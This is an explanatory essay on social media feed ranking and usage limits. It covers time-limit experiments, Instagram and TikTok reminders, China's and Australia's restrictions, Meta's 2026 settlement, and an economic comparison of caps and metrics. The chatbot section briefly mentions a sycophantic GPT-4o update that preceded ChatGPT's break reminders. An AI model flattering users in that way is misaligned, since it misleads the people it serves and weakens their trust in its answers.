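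The usual reply to the charge that only well-being rankings impose values is that no ranking is neutral. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. A company that ranks by engagement is therefore already influencing people, whether or not it intends to. This answers the charge, but it doesn't show that a company should be trusted to choose better values.

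Brady replies that a feed can avoid judging content. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, he describes the alternative Bluesky feed as evening out whose voices people hear. The feed still depends on a judgement that extreme accounts shouldn't get more attention than others, but this is probably easier to defend than a list of approved opinions.

A better approach is to let users choose what their feeds prioritise. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* sets the weights for each person's feed from a 57-question survey of their values. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds from goals that users write in plain language. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) builds feeds from interviews about what people want to see. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 50% in the baseline. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control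 and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduce MySky, a feed that lets Bluesky users see and change how it ranks posts.

At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used such controls. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. So the company still decides what most users get, and controls work best for letting those who disagree opt out.

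Some cases remain hard even with good controls. Stray, Halevy and their co-authors ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should show that user the dieting videos they ask for. A preference theorist could say no by appealing to what the user would want when well, but the platform would have to guess what that is.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried to reduce partisan hostility mainly for society's benefit, and participants had a slightly worse experience as a result. Like a tax, this needs its own justification. It isn't paternalism, because the aim wasn't to protect users from themselves.

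### Losing time to rivals

A platform that gives up engagement may lose users' time to a competitor. The size of the loss depends on how much the platform changes its feed. Nearly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, a loss few companies would accept. The rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed active time by less than half a minute a day on each platform, and people stayed longer on X.

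*Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would sacrifice a lot of engagement to get it. YouTube's switch to watch time fits this claim, since the company accepted fewer clicks and kept more viewers. But the argument covers only cases where serving users also brings them back. Retention gives a company no reason to help people who would be better off leaving. Companies do sometimes accept less use, as Facebook did when it made a change that cut the time people spent on it by 50 million hours a day, though Zuckerberg also argued that the change would strengthen the business in the long run.

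### Well-being measures for oversight

A company can also use well-being measures without putting them in a ranking formula. Stray proposes that the company involve the community its system affects and choose a metric with them. The company would then use the metric to judge managers, direct the algorithm or both, and keep revising it as results come in. The community might include people who don't use the product, and a survey inside the feed would not reach them.

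Using the metric to judge managers avoids some of the difficulties of using it to rank posts. Nobody has to trace a change in well-being to a particular post, and the evaluation can wait a year for survey answers. Life-satisfaction scales are nearly useless for ranking posts but may be good enough for judging managers. The measures can also combine surveys with other records. Partnership on AI cites the OECD's Better Life Index, which includes both crime rates and whether people feel safe walking alone at night.

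A product's effect on well-being is hard to isolate because well-being also changes for other reasons, such as a factory closing in a town. Partnership on AI describes a method from the engineering body IEEE that measures users' well-being before and after a product change and compares them with people who don't use the product. But non-users may differ in other ways, so a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version would be a better comparison. To measure effects that spread between people, a company could change the ranking in some towns and not in others, although online friendships would carry some effects between towns.

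Managers whose promotion depends on a well-being score will look for ways to raise it, including changing the survey. An outside body could run the survey to reduce this risk. It could also keep some questions out of both the ranking formula and the managers' targets, so nobody inside the company has a reason to optimise them.

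## Usage limits and their measured effects

Time spent on a product is much easier to measure than well-being, so a company or a government can restrict how long people use the product instead of changing its ranking formula. The table lists six kinds of usage limit, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of limit | Who can get past it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in reminder | Anyone, by never turning it on | Instagram's Take a Break, from 2021 |
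| Default reminder | Anyone, by dismissing it | Take a Break on teenagers' accounts since late 2024 |
| Limit the user can lift | The user | The app timers built into phones |
| Limit only a parent can lift | A parent | Meta's two-hour daily limit for teenagers, agreed in August 2026 |
| Hard cap | Nobody, in principle | China's limits on online gaming for under-18s |
| Age ban | Nobody under the set age, in principle | Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s |

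People use the terms "hard cap" and "limit" loosely. *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls Meta's two-hour limit a "hard cap", although a parent can lift it. TikTok's 60-minute "limit" for teenagers is in practice a reminder, because they can easily bypass it.

### Why anyone would want a limit

If people always did what was best for them, a limit could only make them worse off, because it takes options away. Economists attribute the demand for limits to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. John writes in *When Commitment Fails* that people with this bias do too much of what is pleasant now but has bad consequences later. If they realise this, they will pay for a commitment device, which removes the tempting option in advance.

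Suppose another half-hour of scrolling at 11 p.m. brings 5 points of enjoyment and causes 8 points of tiredness the next day. A present-biased person multiplies all future points by a number below 1, say 0.5. At breakfast, both the scrolling and the tiredness are in the future, so the half-hour is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8, or −1.5, and the person plans to stop at 11. At 11 the enjoyment is immediate, so the half-hour is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8, or +1, and the person carries on unless a limit set at breakfast enforces the plan.

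Whether people set a usage limit depends on whether they expect to continue past the time they planned to stop. Someone who wrongly expects to stop at 11 sees no use for a limit and may worry about being locked out. In a set of lecture slides, the economist David Laibson (2018) calls such people naive and says they would never restrict their own choices without some compensating benefit. Opt-in limits may therefore miss many of the people they would help most.

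Other people can also limit someone's use, which Laibson calls private paternalism when a private body does it. His published lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, gives the example of a ban on laptops in the classroom. If screens only distracted neighbours, laptop users could sit in a separate area. A ban for everyone makes more sense if it also protects students from their own temptation.

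A self-imposed hard cap can also leave a person worse off. Suppose that on some evenings a friend is in trouble, and the half-hour online is worth 20 points. The cap then loses 12 points (20 − 8). On an ordinary evening it saves 3, so it is worth having only if such emergencies happen on fewer than one evening in five.

A delay might work better than a cap. If the person has to request extra time 20 minutes ahead, the enjoyment is no longer immediate. On an ordinary evening they would value the extra half-hour at −1.5 and not request it, while in an emergency they would value it at +6 and request it. This works only if the temptation fades within 20 minutes. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that the timers built into Apple and Google phones mostly let users override them at once, and describes the right amount of friction as an open question.

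### Self-set limits against payments

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested self-set limits in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. They examined time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and randomised two treatments independently of each other.

One group could set a daily limit for each app. In most cases, the phone blocked the app when time ran out, and the user couldn't immediately override the block. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one on impulse. For three weeks, the other treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

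| | Self-set limits | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use | −22 minutes (16%) over 12 weeks | −56 minutes (39%) while payments lasted |
| After the payments ended | – | −19 minutes for three weeks, then −12 for the next three |
| Subjective well-being (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | +0.09 |

Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of the people offered them set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks. This is hard to explain unless people expect to use their phones more than they want to.

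The payments worked better and cost about $2.33 a day for someone who cut 56 minutes. People also used their phones less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit, meaning that use today increases the desire to use tomorrow. A limit that cuts use should therefore make later cuts easier.

To estimate how much of people's use was unwanted, Allcott and colleagues built a model with both self-control problems and habit. They conservatively assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which directly accounts for 22 minutes a day. If each minute of regular use leads to another h minutes through habit, removing 22 minutes eventually removes 22/(1 − h) minutes. Using the model, they estimated that 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, was unwanted, which corresponds to an h of about 0.54.

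The 48 minutes is a long-run prediction that the experiment only partly supports. If habit were all that mattered, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people got used to using less. Instead it shrank slightly, which is consistent with some loss of motivation.

Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day in 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes in 13%. A uniform limit strict enough to help the second group would interfere with people in the first who are using their phones as they intend.

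Participants may have set limits because the researchers seemed to want them to. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022) found that such pressure, or confusion, can explain why people sign up for commitment contracts. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks instead of signing up once, and that those who used the limits most also reported more trouble controlling their screen time. This answers the charge of confusion well, but the bigger worry is that the surveys guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they said they wanted. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

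### When a limit becomes a budget

Other experiments found that limits can increase use. Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes ten experiments from 2023 by the marketing researchers Silverman, Srna and Etkin. In the controlled ones, more than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and transcribing dull text for pay. Some set a time at which a reminder would tell them how long they had spent on the fun activity. In most cases these people spent longer on it than people with no limit, even though this reduced their pay.

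A time limit can increase use because people treat it as a budget. Someone who allows themselves $10 a month for coffee feels free to spend all $10. MSI's *Do Online Time Limits Limit Time Online?* calls this "permission" to spend time online up to the limit. Participants rarely noticed the increase. In one experiment, 51% thought the limit had reduced their time online, and only 8% correctly said it had increased it.

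Very low limits did work. In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to choose a low limit (10 to 40 seconds), choose a high limit (three to four minutes), or have no limit. The low-limit group spent less time on the fun activity than the no-limit group.

In another part of the study, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a limit with the app's own tool and used it for two more. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, chosen by 45%, although most of them had been using TikTok for much less than that. Only the 29% who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because it had no control group, and people's use may change from one pair of days to the next even without a limit.

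Two differences between the limits probably help explain why these results seem to contradict those of Allcott and colleagues. The limits in the phone experiment blocked the app, while the others only produced a reminder. The phone experiment also steered people towards their ideal use, which was usually below their current use. A reminder set at a high limit is easy to ignore and leads moderate users to think they have time left.

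### Reminders on Instagram and TikTok

Companies have mostly chosen lenient reminders. In 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, an optional message that suggests a pause after a set time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified about the feature in August 2026 in a trial brought by four states against Meta. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point. Mosseri said the notifications had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

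Around the time of the launch, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of people who used the feature kept it on. Even if true, parents could learn very little from this about how many teenagers used it. If 18 teenagers in 1,000 turn on a reminder and 17 keep it, retention is 94%, but the other 982 never see it. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never published the lower figure.

In the phone experiment, by contrast, Allcott and colleagues report that 89% of the people offered limits used them. They attribute the lower use in ordinary practice partly to platforms burying such tools in menus. In their brief, they suggest that policymakers could require platforms to prompt users to set limits, or to start everyone with a default limit that they can change. A 2019 bill in the US Senate would have set that default at 30 minutes of social media a day.

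Meta turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers in late 2024, which Mosseri said made the earlier figure "entirely moot". A default solves low take-up, but people still have to act on the reminder, and TikTok's experience suggests that few do.

TikTok introduced its 60-minute prompt for minors in March 2023. Kentucky later sued the company, and the state's lawyers accidentally released passages of the complaint that were meant to be redacted. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports an experiment described in those passages, in which the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. This average includes teenagers who never reached 60 minutes and so never saw the prompt. If half of the teenagers in the experiment saw it, it reduced their use by about three minutes a day on average.

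The complaint also alleges that TikTok had three measures of success for the feature. None was time saved, and the first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The company allegedly planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, and an executive approved the feature on condition that it had minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics". TikTok thus treated time spent as a guardrail metric for the feature, although the feature's stated purpose was to help teenagers manage that time.

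These are one side's allegations. TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and noted that it had introduced default limits voluntarily. Whatever TikTok's motives, the measured effect was tiny. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok didn't return to the issue after the test.

### Hard limits in China and Australia

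China has gone much further. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for up to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays only, according to TechSpot.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested whether the 2019 rules worked. They used anonymous records of about 7 billion hours of play between August 2019 and January 2020 from Unity, whose software runs many games. According to PocketGamer.biz's summary, they defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the rules began, heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in any given week. They had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as practically meaningful, so they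 report no reduction instead of claiming that the rules backfired.

The study is strong evidence that the rules didn't transform the market, but weaker evidence about their effect on children. It covers 2.4 billion profiles, more than China's population, so many people must have had several. The rules applied only to minors, so if minors made up a tenth of heavy players, heavy play would fall by only 10% even if every one of them obeyed. The study compares the same market before and after the rules, so ordinary changes between autumn and winter could hide a fall of that size. Children could also have played on an adult's account. The result is therefore mainly evidence about enforcement, and provides little evidence about what happens to a child whom a cap does stop.

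Australia's ban, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, but a child may have several. Someone who loses an account can also open another with a false age, watch without logging in or move to a smaller app. To find out whether the ban works, researchers would need to measure children's total use and what they do with the time they get back.

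Allcott and colleagues conclude in their brief that it is unclear whether bans of this kind are better than unregulated use. They note that young people may be worse at recognising their own self-control problems, but that many benefit from entertainment and from meeting people like themselves. Evidence of overuse alone doesn't justify a ban, because the benefits of use may outweigh the harm. For adults, they estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

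The strongest argument for a ban is about coordination. A teenager who quits alone misses what friends are saying, but this problem mostly disappears if the friends quit too. The brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which users said they benefited from social media when asked to assume that everyone else would keep using it. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off it, the overall effect was negative. A personal time limit can't solve this problem. Families can try to solve it without a law. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to buy a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed.

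School phone bans also make everyone put their phones away at the same time. At least 37 American states had restrictions by May 2026. Allcott and colleagues say a growing number of studies find that such restrictions can improve pupils' well-being, their school results or both. Pupils can still use their phones after school, so these findings may not apply to a ban on accounts.

### Does less use make people feel better?

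In the phone experiment, payments improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations and limits by 0.04. The effects per minute saved were almost the same, so the limits may have helped less only because they cut use by less. The improvement in the payment group came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

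Quitting altogether doesn't seem to help much more than limiting use. The 2026 brief reports that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks in an earlier experiment also improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and that in a 2025 study, five more weeks away from Facebook or Instagram led to an improvement of about 0.05. A two-hour daily cap would probably have an even smaller average effect, though it could matter more to the heaviest users.

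Many trials are too small to find effects of this size. *Causal effects of social media use* (Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 young adults asked to limit social media to 30 minutes a day with 32 who had no limit. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, groups of about 33 can reliably detect only differences of 0.7 standard deviations or more, nearly eight times the effect of the payments. The trial measured each person repeatedly, which makes smaller effects detectable, but probably not effects as small as that of the payments. A null result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence that limits have no effect. A significant result is likely to exaggerate the effect, since only an unusually large estimate could reach significance.

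Trials on families have produced clearer benefits under much stricter conditions. In the SCREENS trial, whole families cut their leisure screen time to about half an hour a day or less for two weeks. Patient Care Online's *Family-Wide Limit on Screen Media Use Improves Youth Mental Health* reports that children aged 4 to 17 had fewer emotional and peer problems and behaved more considerately. But EBSCO's *[Public Health] Crisis Averted* points out that 97% of the children complied because the families handed over their devices, for which they received $75. The trial shows that a strict limit can help when families keep to it, but not that parents could enforce one while their children still had their phones.

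Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* followed 18-to-24-year-olds for two weeks and then invited them to take a week off five platforms. People who accept probably expect to feel better, and that expectation alone may lead them to report an improvement.

*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a 2026 study, surveyed 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England. The researchers used the link between screen time and symptoms to predict how different daily limits would change the share of pupils with serious anxiety or depression. These predictions assume that screen time causes the symptoms and that pupils obey the limit. If anxious pupils turn to their phones for comfort, a limit would cut their screen time without reducing their anxiety as much as predicted.

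A 2025 review, *Problematic Social Media Use Interventions for Mental Health Outcomes in Adolescents*, reports mixed results for usage limits. Some studies link limits to higher life satisfaction. But the review also cites an earlier review of adults, in which limits were the least effective way to improve mental well-being, and a trial of family media plans that did not change teenagers' media use, sleep or depression. The 2025 review suggests that restricting access may not last unless people also learn other ways of coping.

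### Break reminders in AI chatbots

Chatbot companies have started with weak usage limits. OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, a few months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. During long sessions, users see a message suggesting a break, which they can dismiss to continue.

California now requires something similar for children. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or another relationship. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to show a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law on AI companions also requires a notice every three hours, for users of any age, but it only has to tell them that they aren't talking to a person.

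California's reminder appears only after three hours, so a teenager could talk to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening without seeing it. TikTok's prompt appeared after one hour and barely affected teenagers. California's rule also depends on the operator knowing the user's age.

A stricter rule would also cause problems, because people use assistants for homework and work as well as for company. A fixed cap would treat an afternoon spent fixing a program the same as one spent avoiding friends, and it could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. These problems are a reason to let users extend a limit after a short delay, and to test different delays on different groups to see which ones people can tolerate.

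### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta agreed to the most detailed usage limits that any American platform has accepted. It settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days into the trial at which Mosseri testified, and denied any wrongdoing. PPC Land (2026) goes through the terms, most of which Meta has until late February 2027 to put into effect:

- Teenagers get a default maximum of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook together, which resets at midnight.
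- By late December 2026, the apps have to pause at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use and show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use. These interruptions must become longer or more prominent as they go on.
- The apps close from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging and settings, and send no ordinary notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- Notifications are also off during school hours.

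Only a supervising parent can loosen the daily limit. Before the change takes effect, Meta has to ask the parent whether it should last for a day, a week, 30 days or until further notice. This is sensible, since a parent who gives way for a day doesn't have to remember to restore the limit.

Two hours is well above typical use. Meta's internal milestones projected that the average user would spend 46 minutes a day on Instagram in 2026. Suppose five teenagers use the apps for 20, 40, 60, 100 and 240 minutes a day. The limit cuts the last to 120 and doesn't affect the others, so the average falls from 92 minutes to 68. Targeting the heaviest user is probably the right priority. But if the other four start to treat two hours as their allowance, as the budgeting experiments suggest they might, their extra use will offset some of that reduction. The pauses at 60 and 90 minutes may help to prevent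 this.

The terms tighten if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become subject to equivalent limits, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an independent audit:

| | At first | If all three rivals adopt equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app and 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limits last | 5 years | The full 10-year term |

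The limit would fall by half for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but the total would stay the same for one who splits their time evenly between Instagram and Facebook.

The condition addresses a real problem, since teenagers locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. But it gives each rival a reason to stay out. Any of the three can stop the tighter terms from applying to Meta, and a company that stays out may gain the time that teenagers no longer spend on Instagram. A law that binds all the companies would avoid this.

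Meta would also owe the states $5 billion over ten years, on top of about $12.2 billion, if the rivals adopt the limits and take on comparable payments. The extra payment would average roughly $500 million a year, or 0.25% of the $201 billion in revenue that PBS gives for 2025. Meta has still publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, perhaps because it considers equal rules worth the extra money or because it doesn't expect to have to pay it.

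### Defending a two-hour cap

A cap on minutes depends on how somebody counts the minutes, so teenagers and Meta can both meet it without any real change in use. The states' lawyers clearly expected this, and much of the agreement consists of rules to protect the count:

| Way round the cap | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Open a second account | Linked accounts share one allowance, and Meta has to look for unlinked ones through device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses |
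| Reach the feed through a message | Meta has to block access to wider features from messaging during the lockout |
| Stretch short videos into long ones | Compilations, and videos padded with silence or a still image, count towards the limit |
| Claim to be an adult | Meta has to check ages, and a user gets at most three attempts per method in 24 hours |

Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the limit. Both exemptions make sense, since cutting off messages could isolate a teenager who needs help, and a documentary is less likely than a stream of short clips to keep someone watching by accident. But they mean that counted time can differ from total time. A teenager who spends 120 minutes on short videos, 50 on two long ones and 40 on messages has used the apps for three and a half hours, but only two hours count.

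Meta could also encourage this without breaking the rules. When a teenager reaches the limit, the rules forbid Meta from recommending messaging or long videos, but it can show a badge for unread messages. Over the following years, it could develop its long videos and messaging so that teenagers spend much more time on them. Its teams would have an ordinary commercial reason to do so, since those are the areas where teenagers' use could still grow.

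Age checks will mistake some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. Within two years, Meta's own methods may wrongly pass up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. The digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that the agreement sets no maximum for adults who are wrongly given a teenager's account and have to appeal.

EFF mainly objects that all these defences need more surveillance. Meta has to match people's devices and phone numbers to find second accounts, and monitor how adults behave to catch teenagers posing as adults. A teenager who wants a looser limit has to accept supervision, which shows a parent the usernames of everyone the teenager exchanges messages with. That could be dangerous for a gay teenager with hostile parents, for example. EFF would rather give users of every age good tools and let them set their own limits.

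So few teenagers turned on Take a Break that this position is hard to defend as a way of reducing heavy use. Allcott and colleagues add that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may have little interest in committing to limits. But EFF's complaint is partly about who should decide, and low take-up doesn't answer that. Some teenagers presumably ignored the reminder because they were content with how they spent their time.

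Other critics think the agreement restricts the wrong thing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford University, who notes that the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place, and Meetali Jain of the group Tech Justice Law, who says it relies too heavily on parents.

An independent auditor will receive data on how the pauses affect teenagers who average at least 60 or 90 minutes a day. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures. A simple comparison over time would also overstate the pauses' effect, because teenagers picked for unusually heavy use in one month will tend to use the apps less in the next, with or without pauses.

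AEI, a think tank, calls the settlement "a 10-year experiment". An experiment needs a comparison group, which Florida, Texas and New Mexico may happen to provide. They took Meta to trial separately and aren't part of the agreement. If Meta leaves teenagers' accounts there unchanged, researchers could compare changes in sleep, total screen time and well-being in those states with changes elsewhere.

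## Changing the objective compared with capping use

Meta's settlement restricts how long teenagers can use its apps but still lets the company rank their feeds for engagement. A company could instead rank for something better than engagement and let people stay as long as they like. The three feeds show how much the results can differ. Design A takes 60 minutes a day and is worth 60 points to the user, B takes 90 minutes and is worth 15, and C takes 40 minutes and is worth 48.

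A company that wants as much of people's time as possible solves this problem:

maximise minutes

A cap of T minutes adds a constraint and leaves the objective alone:

maximise minutes, subject to minutes ≤ T

A new metric changes what the company looks for within every minute:

maximise value

Suppose B is worth 0.5 points a minute for the first hour and −0.5 points a minute after that, when people would be better off asleep. This gives 30 − 15, or 15 points. Suppose also that each minute of A or C is worth the same as any other. A cap on use doesn't remove B from the menu, but it does cut B short:

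| Daily cap | A: minutes, value | B: minutes, value | C: minutes, value | Design with the most minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 60 | 90, 15 | 40, 48 | B |
| 75 minutes | 60, 60 | 75, 22.5 | 40, 48 | B |
| 60 minutes | 60, 60 | 60, 30 | 40, 48 | A and B tie |
| 40 minutes | 40, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 48 | All three tie |

A 60-minute cap doubles B's value by removing the bad half-hour. Switching from B to A raises the value to 60 because it also improves the remaining hour. Either way, the company loses 30 minutes of use per user.

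If B's first hour were as good as A's, at 1 point a minute, the cap alone would bring B to 60 points and switching to A would add nothing. So the choice between a cap and a new metric depends partly on whether the harm comes from the length of use or from what people see. A cap can help a teenager who scrolls until 2 a.m., but it does much less for one whose first 20 minutes are full of dieting videos.

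### What a cap does to the designer's choice

Under the 60-minute cap, a designer who maximises time no longer prefers B to A, since both fill the hour. Even slight concern for users can then lead the designer to choose A. Suppose the company scores each design by its minutes plus w times its value. Without a cap, A beats B only if w is above 0.67. With a 75-minute cap, w must be above 0.4, and with a 60-minute cap, it only needs to be above zero. A cap can therefore reduce the minutes a company gives up by adopting a better objective, which is a reason to consider using both.

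The tie depends on everyone using A for exactly an hour. Suppose instead that half of A's users want 40 minutes and half want 80, while everyone stays on B for 90. With the cap, A averages 50 minutes and B 60, so the designer prefers B again, and A wins only if w exceeds 0.5. The cap removes the reward for keeping people beyond an hour, but the company still gains by raising everyone's use to an hour.

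### Prices and quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should fix the amount of something and when it should charge a price for each unit. A regulator with full knowledge can get the same result either way, but the results differ if it must choose before it knows what the activity is worth. Applied to a feed, Weitzman's formula compares a cap on minutes with a fixed penalty per minute of use.

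Suppose an extra minute becomes less valuable to the user by b for each minute already spent, while the harm from an extra minute rises by h. On some days people have more reason to be online than the regulator expected, and on others less. This moves the value of every minute up or down by an amount with variance σ². If people use the feed until the value of another minute equals the penalty, then on average:

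advantage of the penalty over the cap = σ²(b − h) / 2b²

The cap is better when h is larger than b, meaning that the harm from extra minutes rises faster than their value falls.

For example, suppose b is 0.02 and, on a given day, every minute is worth 0.6 points more than expected. With a penalty, people stay 0.6/b = 30 minutes longer. With a cap, they can't stay any longer. Ideally, they would stay only 0.6/(b + h) minutes longer, because each extra minute does more harm than the last. Missing this ideal by m minutes loses ½(b + h)m² points.

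| | Harm rises slowly (h = 0.01) | Harm rises steeply (h = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal change in use | +20 minutes | +10 minutes |
| Change with a penalty | +30 minutes | +30 minutes |
| Change with a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from the penalty | 1.5 points | 12 points |
| Loss from the cap | 6 points | 3 points |

If the cap holds use at exactly the set level, the losses are the same on days when minutes are worth 0.6 points less than expected. Late-night use on a school day probably resembles the right-hand column, because the harm rises sharply once scrolling cuts into sleep. A Saturday afternoon is more like the left-hand column. The formula therefore supports closing an app at night more strongly than limiting its total daily use.

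The analogy fails in several ways. Weitzman's quantity is exact, but people can stop before they reach a usage cap, so on days when they have little reason to be online, a cap does better than the formula implies. The formula also treats the value of a minute as fixed, but a platform can redesign its feed to make stopping harder. And people's behaviour may be a poor guide to what a minute is worth to them.

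The biggest problem with a cap is that it limits minutes rather than harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but a minute of messages from a friend affects a user very differently from a minute of messages from a blackmailer. A penalty on minutes has the same defect. It would discourage long use of B without making the first hour any better, so it isn't a substitute for a metric of well-being.

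### Practical differences

Setting a cap requires knowing roughly when use stops being good for people. Mistakes do fairly little harm in the example. With B, a cap that is 15 minutes too high still leaves users with 22.5 points, and one that is 20 minutes too low leaves them with 20. Both are better than no cap. A mistaken cap can deprive users of at most the value of the minutes they lose. Choosing a new metric takes much more knowledge, because the company has to estimate what makes one post better than another, and its predictions of survey answers are weak. If the metric is wrong, an optimiser could also find a design that scores well on it but is worse than B.

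A cap on use is much easier to check than a change to the objective. Anyone with a test account and a clock can find out whether an app closes after two hours. A company's objective is spread across its training data, ranking weights, launch tests and team targets, so an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell what the company rewards overall.

Companies can game either approach. A cap leaves them free to expand whatever it doesn't count, such as messages and long videos in Meta's settlement. It also gives them a reason to show more advertisements per minute, since they can't earn more from the heaviest users by adding minutes. With a new metric, they can pick a convenient survey question, and creators can imitate whatever scores well.

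A single cap also sets the same limit for every user, although self-control problems varied widely among participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. A ranking formula can respond to each person separately, but only to differences that its metric measures.

For adults, a cap they can't lift seems a greater intrusion on free choice than a change to the feed's objective, which lets them stay as long as they like. But it is harder to hold anyone to account for a new objective, because users can't see the feed they would otherwise have had, whereas people locked out of an app know about it and can complain.

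In the three-feed example, the company loses the same number of minutes from the cap as from the switch to A, but in practice the losses may differ. A cap takes minutes only from people who would exceed it, and they may spend those minutes on a rival's app. A better ranking may keep those people on the company's own app. The alternative rankings that outside researchers have tested barely changed active time, though a company that fully replaced engagement as its objective might lose far more.

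### Guardrails and feeds without profiles

A guardrail metric is a constraint, like a cap, but it can apply to something closer to the harm. Suppose the company with three feeds may launch only designs worth at least 40 points. This rules out B, so a designer who maximises time picks A, and users get the full 60 points without any limit on their use. The guardrail prevents the worst results, but it gives no one a reason to do better than the minimum. If an engineer invents a design that takes 85 minutes and is worth 41 points, the company will switch to it.

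Changing the objective also requires the company to measure value, or at least some part of it. Late-night use is one of the easier things to measure. A rule that no launch may increase the number of teenagers online after midnight would be nearly as easy to check as a cap, and the company could meet it by changing its ranking, its notifications or anything else.

Another way to limit the optimiser is to stop it from personalising the feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use a profile of the user. The company can still maximise engagement in that version, for example by putting the most popular posts first, but it can't learn what keeps a particular person scrolling. A regulator can check compliance by giving two accounts different histories and comparing their feeds.

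Removing personalisation doesn't make a feed good for people. Meta's nearly chronological feeds reduced time spent but contained a larger share of untrustworthy content. The European rule requires only that a non-personalised option exists, so most people will probably stay with the default.

### The New Mexico judgment

In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court had to choose between these remedies. He ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. The nuisance was psychological harm to young people and their sexual exploitation, which also burdened schools, hospitals and the police. A jury had already found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a $375 million penalty. Biedscheid added a $567 million fund, mostly for treatment,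 and ordered Meta to follow a list of requirements for five years.

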